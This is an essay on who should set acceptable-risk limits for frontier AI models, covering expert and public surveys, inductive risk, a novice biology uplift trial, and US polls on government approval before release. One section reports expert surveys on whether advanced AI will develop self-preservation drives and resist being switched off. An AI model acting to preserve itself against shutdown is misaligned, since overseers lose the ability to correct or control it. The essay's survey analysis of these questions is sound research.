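The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and they weighed the two differently. In a statistical model of the overall ratings, benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk for the experts and about twice as much for the public. Technical knowledge can correct a mistaken estimate of risk, but it can't show that either weighting is right.

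The experts were less worried than the public about some scenarios and more worried about others. They thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity within ten years than the public did (−76.0 against −19.8), and they saw far less personal risk in self-driving cars. But they saw more risk than the public did in AI dividing society (58.3 against 46.7) and in AI knowing everything about them (74.4 against 60.8). The two groups also ranked the scenarios similarly by overall value (correlation 0.86).

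The study can't show which group was right, because the scenarios lie in the future. Both groups could be right about personal risk, since an AI researcher's job may be safer than a translator's. For the scenario in which AI threatens their own careers, the experts' average risk rating was −13.3 and the public's was 15.1.

One finding does support the technocrats. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended strongly to see less benefit in it (a correlation of −0.64), while this link was much weaker among experts (−0.30). A model that designs new drugs could be both very useful and very dangerous, and people who rate both risk and benefit by their general feeling about AI may struggle to weigh one against the other. But these were quick reactions, with half the participants finishing the whole survey in under ten minutes. The differences between the groups were also generally small,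 and may partly reflect the fact that the experts were younger and mostly men.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed many more experts, reaching 4,260 AI researchers around the world in mid-2024. Of the researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 official survey. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The comparison is rough, since one sample is global and the other national, but it suggests that researchers and the public disagree more about how AI will benefit people than about how it could hurt them. People who doubt that they will share in the gains may have good reasons, which expertise in neural networks would not refute.

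### Fast releases and secret results

Developers release new frontier models every few months, and democratic procedures rarely move that fast. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) presents this argument for expert leadership alongside the case for participation. A French citizens' convention on climate needed seven sessions over several months. In Brazil, a commission began work on a unified AI bill in March 2022 and took 240 days, and the Senate did not pass the bill until December 2024.

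Ter-Minassian cites the Covid-19 lockdowns as an example of expertise overriding public opinion. But in most democracies, elected politicians ordered the lockdowns on the advice of scientists. A virus also spreads whether or not a government is ready, whereas a company can postpone an AI launch.

The need for speed is a good reason not to hold a vote on every model. It does not justify letting experts choose the risk limit, because one limit can apply to many models, just as one accident rate applies to many aircraft. Public input may not have to be slow, either. Tech Policy Press' *The Participatory Turn* argues that a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would be enough to provide it quickly. But if testers found that a released model was giving out working instructions for a nerve agent, someone would have to withdraw it within hours, before any parliament could debate it. In an emergency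 like that, the need for speed supports letting experts decide, at least until an elected body can review the decision.

Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. A full report of a bioweapons test would show which dangerous questions the model had answered correctly, and a full report on its safeguards would show how testers got round them. Publishing either would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. A small number of trusted people therefore have to read the results and explain them to everyone else. These people don't have to work for the developer. The evaluation group METR, for example, has reviewed an Anthropic risk report with access to material that the company left out of the public version. Similarly, elected politicians oversee intelligence agencies through committees that read secret documents. Secrecy restricts who can assess a model, but a government can safely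 publish the limit it has to meet.

### The institutions that already exist

A person can oppose wider public participation without wanting experts to rule. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) rejects the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing government structures, and uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice. He also thinks it is morally short-sighted and not the right response to the injustices that prompt people to ask for it. He would rather improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government.

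A lobbyist can spend a week on a consultation about AI models, but a parent with two jobs can't. An open process may therefore give more influence to people who already have plenty.

Himmelreich's claim about overlap is less convincing for acceptable risk. The European Union has an AI Act, a Commission with powers to enforce it and a scientific panel, but its Code of Practice still lets each company set its own risk limit. His doubt about legitimacy also seems weaker here. Customers can leave a firm that sells a chatbot, so the firm may not govern anybody, but nobody can opt out of a pandemic that the chatbot helped to start.

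Other critics of Himmelreich's position question the institutions themselves. *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues that calls for outside democratic control underestimate how much AI already influences democratic processes. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider plausible but mistaken, though they accept that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Even if Himmelreich is right, his argument leaves the decision with elected governments and the officials who answer to them, not with experts.

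### How much do the experts know?

The case for letting experts decide depends on their ability to judge the danger, but they disagree enormously about the largest dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, with another computer scientist, Yann LeCun, who puts it below 1%. To find out why experts disagree, Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

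Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They believed that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, and 51% expected drives for self-preservation and control to emerge in advanced systems. Even so, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The disagreement between the two clusters is more basic than one between aviation engineers over how often a valve fails, because it is about whether the technology will have goals of its own.

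Many of these experts also knew little about AI safety research. All of them had some knowledge of machine learning algorithms, but 63% knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Similarly, 58% knew at most the name of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than people. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well thought that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

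Field suggests that some scepticism about catastrophe comes from not knowing this research, but the link may also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23. Field also gave each participant one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article, and their opinions barely changed. The survey was small, only about one in ten of those invited took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study. Opinions may also have changed since the survey as models have improved.

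In the much larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry.

Experts and the public are still not equally good judges. Two scientists who disagree about the far future can still agree on whether a model gave correct instructions for growing a virus. Expertise is much more reliable for judging what a model can do today than for forecasting what its successors will do. But the split among experts makes it harder to give them the final decision, because a government could largely settle the question by choosing which experts to appoint. Field's safety researchers averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while the industry respondents averaged 3.6.

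### Whom the experts work for

The people who know a frontier model best usually work for the company that built it. They have access to the model, the records of its training and the unpublished test results, while outsiders see only what the company shares. Many of them also own shares in the company, so a delayed release may cost them money.

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their jobs may not be the cause, since people who worry less may be more willing to take them. But company researchers were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7%, compared with 4% of other researchers). Across the whole survey, most researchers thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities.

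Experts outside the companies can have interests of their own. Safety researchers depend on jobs and grants that exist because people take the risk of catastrophe seriously, and academics may need a company's money or computers. But these interests favor different conclusions about the risk. Unlike these researchers, an executive can release a model, and may have to judge its safety with a launch date approaching. American courts remove jurors for bias as well as for incompetence. Brennan aimed his principle at ignorant voters, but it would also disqualify a biased executive.

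## Can experts measure the risk while the public sets the limit?

Under the usual compromise, experts estimate how dangerous a model is, and the public, normally through its elected representatives, decides how much danger to accept. This spares voters from reading test reports and virologists from deciding what a life is worth. It works only if experts can make their estimates without also making decisions that belong to the public.

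### Where the division comes from

In the early 1980s, critics were attacking American regulators' decisions on saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, and Congress ordered a study of how agencies judged such hazards. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), divides regulation into risk assessment and risk management. Risk assessment uses the available facts to describe how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. Risk management involves choosing among possible responses, taking economic, social and political concerns into account. To assess a chemical, experts find out whether it causes a disease, how the chance of disease rises with the dose, and how much of the chemical people take in. They then combine the answers into a description of the risk and its uncertainty.

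The committee, whose members included Paul Slovic, wanted a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risk and managing it, but it rejected proposals to give the two jobs to separate organisations. It argued that assessors and managers need to talk to each other, and that a separate body would be slower to produce what regulators needed. It preferred written assessments and independent scientific review.

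Those reasons are weaker for AI, because a developer, unlike a regulator, profits from releasing what it tests. The argument for separate organisations is therefore stronger for AI than in the situation the committee considered.

The National Research Council also accepted that assessment can involve policy as well as science, because assessors have to make choices when data are missing. For instance, they have to choose a mathematical model to infer the effects of low doses from those of high ones. The council proposed uniform guidelines that would settle such choices in advance.

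The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends a similar division for democratic government in general, in which citizens choose the aims and experts choose the means. Citizens stay equal because nobody's aims count for more if she is better educated. A taxi passenger is in charge in a similar way even if she can't drive, but she will notice if the taxi takes her to the wrong town. Voters, by contrast, would probably see no difference for years if they had set a limit of a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster and experts let through a model with a one-in-100 chance.

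### From a public limit to a verdict

Suppose a legislature consults the public and decides that releasing a model may add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than a thousand people.

Specialists then build a risk model. They estimate that ten groups without trained biologists attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success using the ordinary internet. The chance that at least one group succeeds is therefore about one in 10,000 per year. An AI model that doubled each group's chance would add another one in 10,000, which equals the limit, so the specialists set the capability threshold at doubling a novice's chance of success.

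Because testers can't ask people to make a weapon, they give novices harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, and let half of them use the model. If the novices with the model succeed less than twice as often as the others, the developer may release the model. Otherwise the developer has to add safeguards and test again, or withhold it.

The public has set only the first number, and the verdict depends just as much on the others. If the specialists thought that a hundred groups were trying rather than ten, the yearly chance without AI would be one in 1,000, and the same public limit would allow success rates to rise by only 10%. A trial with a few hundred novices could hardly detect a rise that small. Someone who wanted a particular verdict could get it without touching the public's limit by changing the estimated number of groups, which few outsiders could check.

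At the AI Action Summit in 2025, people from the nuclear and aviation industries met AI developers and officials to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD's account, several participants raised the problem of translating between risk thresholds and capability thresholds.

### How much evidence is enough?

Even a good test leaves some doubt, so someone has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to declare a model under the threshold. Philosophers call the chance of getting this wrong inductive risk, which is the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

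Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid ethical judgements when deciding how much evidence is enough. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand much stronger evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects, because poisoning a patient is worse than selling a faulty belt. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had put the question that way.

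If Rudner is right, experts who measure the risk also make part of the decision that the compromise leaves to the public. A legislature may set the limit at one in 10,000, but testers who need to be 90% confident that a model is under the limit will approve more models that exceed it than testers who need to be 99.9% confident.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds the same problem at earlier stages of research. Toxicologists who compare animals that received a chemical with animals that did not must choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference counts as an effect. A strict standard produces fewer false positives, in which a harmless chemical looks dangerous, but more false negatives, in which a dangerous one looks harmless. A lax standard does the reverse. To reduce both errors, they need a better experiment, such as one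 with more animals. Which error to tolerate depends on how bad it is to ban a useful chemical compared with letting people get cancer.

Scientists face similar choices when they select a method, sort unclear data and interpret the results. AI testers must decide whether a half-correct answer about a pathogen counts as dangerous, and how many days to spend attacking a safeguard before they call it secure. The harm a mistake could cause affects how much evidence a tester should ask for, though Douglas does not think values can replace that evidence.

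### Reporting the probability instead

A scientist could avoid the problem by not declaring anything safe. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (not the Jeffrey who defends limited epistocracy) argued in 1956 that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. One advantage is that the same finding can inform many decisions. A 5% chance that a model is dangerous might be tolerable if twenty researchers will use it in a locked laboratory, but not if anyone can download it.

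Some simple arithmetic shows how such a division could work. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, L the loss if it is, and B the benefit if it is not. Releasing it brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)B and an expected loss of pL. The release is worthwhile only if the benefit is larger, which means that

p < B / (B + L)

Suppose the testers report that p is 5%. One minister thinks the loss would be nine times as large as the benefit. Her limit is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, so she approves the release. Counting the benefit as 1, she expects a gain of 0.95 and a loss of 0.45. Her colleague thinks the loss would be 99 times as large as the benefit, which makes his limit 1%. He expects the same gain but a loss of 4.95, so he refuses. Both accept the 5% estimate, and more testing might not resolve their disagreement. If a further study lowered the estimate to 3%, neither would change their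 decision.

The formula is a simplification. It assumes a model is either dangerous or not, and it uses expected value, which a person with a special dread of catastrophe might reject. It also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence, which is often sensible when a better estimate could change the decision.

Rudner had already answered Jeffrey's point by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%, and needed some standard of evidence to accept it. He was right, but this often makes little difference. The first minister would make the same decision if the estimate were 4% or 6%. It matters much more when the scientist can honestly give only a range of 0.1% to 20%, as may be true for a kind of attack that has never happened, because her choice of which scenarios to include can then determine the decision.

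Douglas has a more practical objection. People treat what scientists tell them as authoritative, and the final probability doesn't show many of the early choices that shaped it. If testers threw out the half-correct answers in the first week, a minister who receives the figure of 5% can't put them back. *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, by Steele, also defends Rudner's conclusion, partly by considering the form in which advisers have to communicate. The European Union's Code of Practice imposes such a form by requiring tiers of capability. A tester who thinks a model falls between two tiers still has to choose one, and she may reasonably choose the higher tier because wrongly choosing the lower one would be the worse mistake.

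Philosophers still disagree about how widely the argument applies. Brian MacGillivray rejects it for risk assessment and thinks assessors should aim to keep values out. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument but maintain that scientific inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

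Jeffrey's proposal still makes the compromise much better, because testers who report a range of probabilities leave the largest value judgement to the public instead of hiding it in the word "safe". The testers will also make some smaller judgements themselves, but a legislature could ask them to publish their rules before they see any results, much as the 1983 committee recommended for chemicals.

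### A trial with no significant difference

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial much like the one in the invented example. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

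Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759), and a developer might too readily conclude that the models were safe to release.

The data don't support such a firm conclusion. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The capability threshold in the example, a doubling, is well inside that interval.

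The trial was imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore have missed such an effect nearly two times in three, while the usual standard of significance allows a false alarm only one time in twenty. That balance may suit a drug company that has to prove its pill works, but it is strange for a safety test, where missing a real effect could kill people.

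Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a Bayesian analysis, which assigns probabilities to different sizes of effect. They estimated that AI multiplied success in the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35, and put the chance that it helped at all at 78%. The range makes a fivefold increase very unlikely, which is somewhat reassuring.

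These figures also allow a rough version of the report Jeffrey wanted. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 7% chance that AI more than doubled success. That assumption reproduces the 78% almost exactly. If a doubling makes a model dangerous, the minister whose limit is 10% would release this one, while her colleague whose limit is 1% would not. Neither could settle the matter by citing the finding of "no significant difference".

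The 7% comes from a trial that differs from a real attack in several ways. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which attackers would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks, so the trial may make success look too easy. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and developers have since released much more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. An assessor applying the 7% to a current model would have to adjust it for these differences, mostly by judgement.

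### Whom would the experts invite?

People who work on AI policy seem to want a more mixed arrangement than the usual compromise. In the autumn of 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a project by researchers from the OECD, Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The experts rated each of 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

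| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---:|
| **Who should set thresholds?** | |
| Panels of governments, companies, academia, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| **Who should give input?** | |
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
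| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The experts clearly rejected the present arrangement, in which companies mostly set their own thresholds. But they ranked the public last among six sources of input, below the AI companies, even though they strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). Some participants cautioned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. That objection applies more to modeling the risk than to setting the limit, but the survey didn't separate the two because it covered all kinds of thresholds together, including limits on the computing power used in training. It also didn't include the option of having the public set the limit and experts measure the risk, so the ratings can't show how many experts would accept that compromise.

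The experts widely agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that governments should be able to enforce them (1.46). They also thought that risk thresholds should inform decisions about release (1.22). They were much less sure about a strict rule against releasing a model above the threshold (an average of 0.00), and Schuett and colleagues attribute this mainly to unreliable estimates of risk. Respondents from companies were also less supportive than others of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, the central step of the worked example (−0.08, compared with 0.70).

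The project included a public consultation, but it provides little information about the public. It was announced on the OECD's AI policy website, by email and on LinkedIn. Only 45 people took part, and at least three of them had also answered the expert survey. One of the six questions asked which publications on AI risk thresholds they had found useful, which would probably have led people who had never read one to quit.

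### Working together at each stage

The National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) proposed a different arrangement from the 1983 report. Its committee objected to the idea that scientists should finish their analysis before anyone else starts to deliberate. It wanted scientists, officials and the people affected to work together at every stage, from choosing what to study to describing the result. The National Academies call this an analytic-deliberative process.

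The committee's main reason was that experts working alone can give a careful answer to the wrong question. In East Liverpool, Ohio, people fought for more than a decade over a hazardous waste incinerator. Test burns meant to reduce the uncertainty made the controversy worse. Some residents thought an incinerator would encourage industry to produce more hazardous waste, which no test burn could disprove. Others feared that by the time the tests were over, the owners would have invested so much that the government could no longer refuse permission. AI has the same problem when testers don't examine a model until after its developer has paid to train it.

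At Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the government spent heavily on studies of whether radioactive waste might leak from a proposed underground storage site. Many Nevadans had a different objection, that it was unfair to send everyone else's waste to a state that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the country's nuclear test site.

For AI, a joint process could let the public ask for tests that specialists had not planned, such as how well a model helps criminals defraud old people. The public could also discuss with the testers how many dangerous models they should be willing to miss to avoid holding back a harmless one. The testers would still do the calculations. This deals with inductive risk more thoroughly than Jeffrey's proposal does, because the public hears about a value judgement while there is still time to change it.

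Involving the public in these discussions takes considerable time and money. Someone has to teach lay participants enough to follow the discussion, or find technical advisers they trust, and people without money or an organisation need help to take part at all. Some participants will also ask for further analysis only to delay a decision they dislike. The National Academies reply that leaving people out can take more time and money in the end, because those people go to court and attack the technical work when their real complaint is about something else. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Nobody had carefully evaluated many of the committee's own examples or clearly defined success.

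A government would not have to repeat the whole process for every decision. For routine permits, the committee suggested that broad deliberation shape a general procedure, which officials would then apply, with appeals and regular reviews. It recommended the fullest version of the process for rare, enormous decisions such as Yucca Mountain. Power plants fall in between, because each one can affect many people but resembles the last. New AI models are probably most like power plants. A joint group could agree on the harms, the risk model and the standard of evidence, and revise them every year or so. Testers could then apply these rules to each release. Some members of the group would need clearance to see dangerous test results.

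Even when citizens help rank risks, the results may have no effect. In 1992 California began a project to rank environmental risks, with input from a wide variety of citizens. Because of their input, the project paid more attention to which communities bore the most risk. Opponents argued that ranking certain kinds of harm to human welfare was unscientific, and the state's wider political system overturned the project's conclusions.

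## Do people want the government to approve AI models before release?

Large majorities of Americans support almost every check on AI models that pollsters describe to them, but these checks give the government different amounts of power. Under government approval, a developer can't release a model until a public body has reviewed it and agreed. A government could instead test models without the power to block them, or let companies release models freely and intervene only when it finds a danger. Someone could want every model tested without wanting companies to wait for permission to release them.

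### What the pollsters asked

The polls come from sponsors with different interests. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which promotes American leadership in technology. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) dates the survey to September 2025. Quinnipiac University ran the poll reported in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the polling company Verasight paid for its own survey, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a poll by a Washington group that favours regulation. The University of Maryland ran the remaining survey, Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

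| Proposal | Poll | Sample | In favour |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Vigers and Lall | US adults, 2025 | 80% |
| Make companies meet independent safety standards, even if development slows | Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 adults, September 2026 | 86% |
| Government safety testing | AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, June 2026 | 59% |
| A law requiring companies to test models before release | AI Policy Institute | Same | 71% |
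| A formal safety review before release | AI Policy Institute | Same | 65% |
| Independent review before release | Verasight | 1,690 adults, June 2026 | 89% |
| Federal power to block a risky system | Verasight | Same | 80% |
| A government test that decision-making programs must pass before use | Program for Public Consultation | 1,202 adults, July–August 2025 | 79% |

The 80% support for a power to block is the highest in the table for letting the government stop a frontier model, but this power is different from an approval requirement. Verasight asked about a system that had already been found to pose a risk. A company could still release a model that nobody had checked, whereas an approval requirement would make it wait. The question also didn't specify how large the risk had to be. Every frontier model poses some risk, so the government could use this power to block all of them or none.

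The AI Policy Institute asked a question closer to approval, comparing the review of AI models with the review of new drugs. 68% preferred "a formal review process" before wide release, and 20% preferred light-touch oversight, in which companies mostly test their own models and the government steps in mainly after something goes wrong. An American company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. But the formal review option did not specify what would happen to a model that did badly, so the 68% may include both people who wanted the government to be able to block a release and people who wanted only a second opinion.

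### How the alternative changes the answer

Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported the 68% as people who "would support" a formal review, though they had only preferred it to a weaker option. The slip hardly matters here, because plain support in the same poll was 65%. In other cases the alternative matters a great deal. The institute's summary, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), highlights six forced choices, all put to the same 1,007 voters:

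| Option with required safeguards | Alternative | Safeguards | Alternative |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Safety and security standards for advanced models | No regulation of AI systems | 78% | 8% |
| Safety and security standards for advanced models | Temporary ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
| Required government review before release | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
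| Local data centres, with rules for AI | Local data centres, with no rules for AI | 73% | 6% |
| Local data centres, with rules for AI | No new local data centres | 47% | 38% |

The institute also offered a choice between the temporary ban and no regulation, and the ban won by 63% to 17%. Only a fifth of voters chose the ban when milder rules were also an option, so campaigners on either side could cite an accurate figure in their favor. Most of these voters seem to want some kind of rules and to prefer milder ones when they are offered.

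This matters for approval because none of the choices distinguished it from milder forms of review. A better question would let people choose among requiring the government to agree to each release, letting the government block a release within a month, and having independent experts publish their findings but leave the decision to the company. Approval might still win, but support for the ban fell from 63% to 21%, which suggests that approval could also lose many of its supporters to one of the other options.

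The third choice in the table is the most relevant to current policy. Eight days before the poll, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit their models voluntarily. Voters preferred required review by almost three to one.

### After hearing both sides

Poll respondents usually react to a sentence or two. The Program for Public Consultation gave its respondents a briefing, then arguments for and against each proposal that experts from both sides of the debate had checked. Between 59% and 69% found each argument against regulation convincing, such as that so much caution would hurt innovation or that companies can deal with risks faster than a government can. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing. Even using the lowest figure for each side, at least 36% of respondents must have found an argument on both sides convincing.

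After hearing the case against regulation, 79% still wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before anyone could use them. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats. In a similar survey in March 2024, 81% of respondents were in favour. The later result deserves more weight than the other polls because respondents had heard the opposing case and many had partly accepted it. The test would also be a form of government approval, since a program that failed could not be used.

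But the programs in question help decide who gets a loan, a job, medical treatment, welfare or a prison sentence. The test would check whether a program might break regulations, make biased decisions or have security flaws. A government tester can check a program that sorts job applications against existing discrimination law, but a frontier model does thousands of things, and no American law states how much help it may give someone who wants to make a virus. A person could reasonably want the hiring program to pass a test and doubt that anyone could write one for the frontier model. The same person could also think the frontier model needs a test more, because it could do more damage. The survey shows that Americans accept the principle of approval for some AI, but not whether they would extend it to frontier models.

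Another weakness is that the sample came from online panels that people choose to join, and the response rate was 7.9%. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population on age, education, party and other characteristics, but weighting can't correct for everything that makes someone willing to read policy arguments online.

### Whom do people trust with the job?

People agree much less about who should do the approving. In the survey that Vigers and Lall describe, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it, and 37% wanted each company to test its own. (People could support more than one tester.) Slightly more people, 54%, wanted the government to write rules. These results fit the compromise in which elected bodies set the limit and experts measure the risk, except that almost as many people, 53%, wanted companies to write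 a shared set of rules.

In AI Policy Institute polling, support for testing was 12 points higher when a law would require companies to run the tests than when government experts would run them. Both questions gave an argument for each side, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, sponsored *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. It asked who should determine whether and how companies develop AI as capable as human experts. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations ranked highest, followed by technology companies. People who knew most about what AI can already do preferred the two kinds of scientific organisation, while those who knew least put the companies first. For guidance on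 AI safety, people trusted university researchers most, and one in five trusted nobody.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked about a wider set of institutions. They surveyed 2,000 American adults through the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. Of these, 48% rated monitoring the most capable AI systems ten out of ten for importance. Respondents were then asked who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above".

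When Sargent and colleagues asked who should run AI systems, the most popular answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose an arrangement, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, and private firms and the US government had moderate support. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but some people may have meant it literally. Who should run the systems is also a different question from who should approve them. Airline passengers, for example, may trust the airline only to run its aircraft and the regulator only to certify them.

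Still, the people who cared most about monitoring leaned towards multinational partnerships, which American voters could not elect or dismiss on their own. Each extra point of importance that respondents gave to monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%. It raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 12% and lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9%. These estimates hold age, income, sex and views on American and Chinese leadership constant.

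University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the national government's ability to regulate AI, while 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Most people can doubt that the government would regulate AI well and still want it to have the power to block a risky model. They may also trust AI companies even less. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had not much trust, or none at all, in the leaders of AI companies.

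### How firm is the support?

Some people tend to agree with any statement an interviewer reads to them, which pollsters call agreement bias. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed with three statements about keeping control of AI, without counterarguments, between 82% and 86% agreed. When it gave both sides' arguments about testing and review, support ranged from 59% to 71%. Some of the difference must come from the content, since an off switch sounds less troublesome than a new bureaucracy. But the wording may also have raised agreement, because for one of the three statements the institute first told respondents that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, then asked whether Congress should make sure someone addresses it.

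In the Future of Life Institute survey, 52% of respondents who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development of advanced AI. Yet heavily regulated development had the most support in the same group. If at least 52% supported it, some of these people must have supported both.

Leaving out a "not sure" answer can also inflate support. Verasight's question about independent review had no such option, and 89% were in favor and 11% against. When the same people were asked who should have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. That 49% is well below the 80% who would let the government block a release. But among those who picked a side, 75% chose the government, so most of the gap may come from people who would also have answered "not sure" to the question about blocking.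 When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a particular model, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

Several poll sponsors have a policy to promote, and they choose the questions. The AI Policy Institute says voters chose mandatory standards "over every alternative", but one alternative, which hardly any voter would find attractive, put all the responsibility for illegal activity on the users of AI models. Sponsorship can't explain the majorities, however. Support was higher in the university polls than on most of the institute's questions about testing and review, partly because the institute gave opposing arguments and let people answer "not sure". Even its least favourable question about federal oversight found 59% in favour and 23% against.

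The drawbacks missing from the questions are a bigger problem. Gallup and Quinnipiac both mentioned slower development, but many people may not see that as a drawback. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life. When the same poll offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a CBS poll from the same month that also found Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

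People value things that a slowdown might delay or prevent. The Future of Life Institute found that 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept, say, a year's delay in a cancer drug to halve the chance of an engineered epidemic. Quinnipiac also did not make people choose between safety and competition with China. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but that it is unclear how they would rank the two. The AI Policy Institute came closer to offering this choice. After it mentioned foreign competitors, 69% preferred to focus on safety review and 19% on helping American companies develop AI quickly, but it did not tell them how far ahead China might get.

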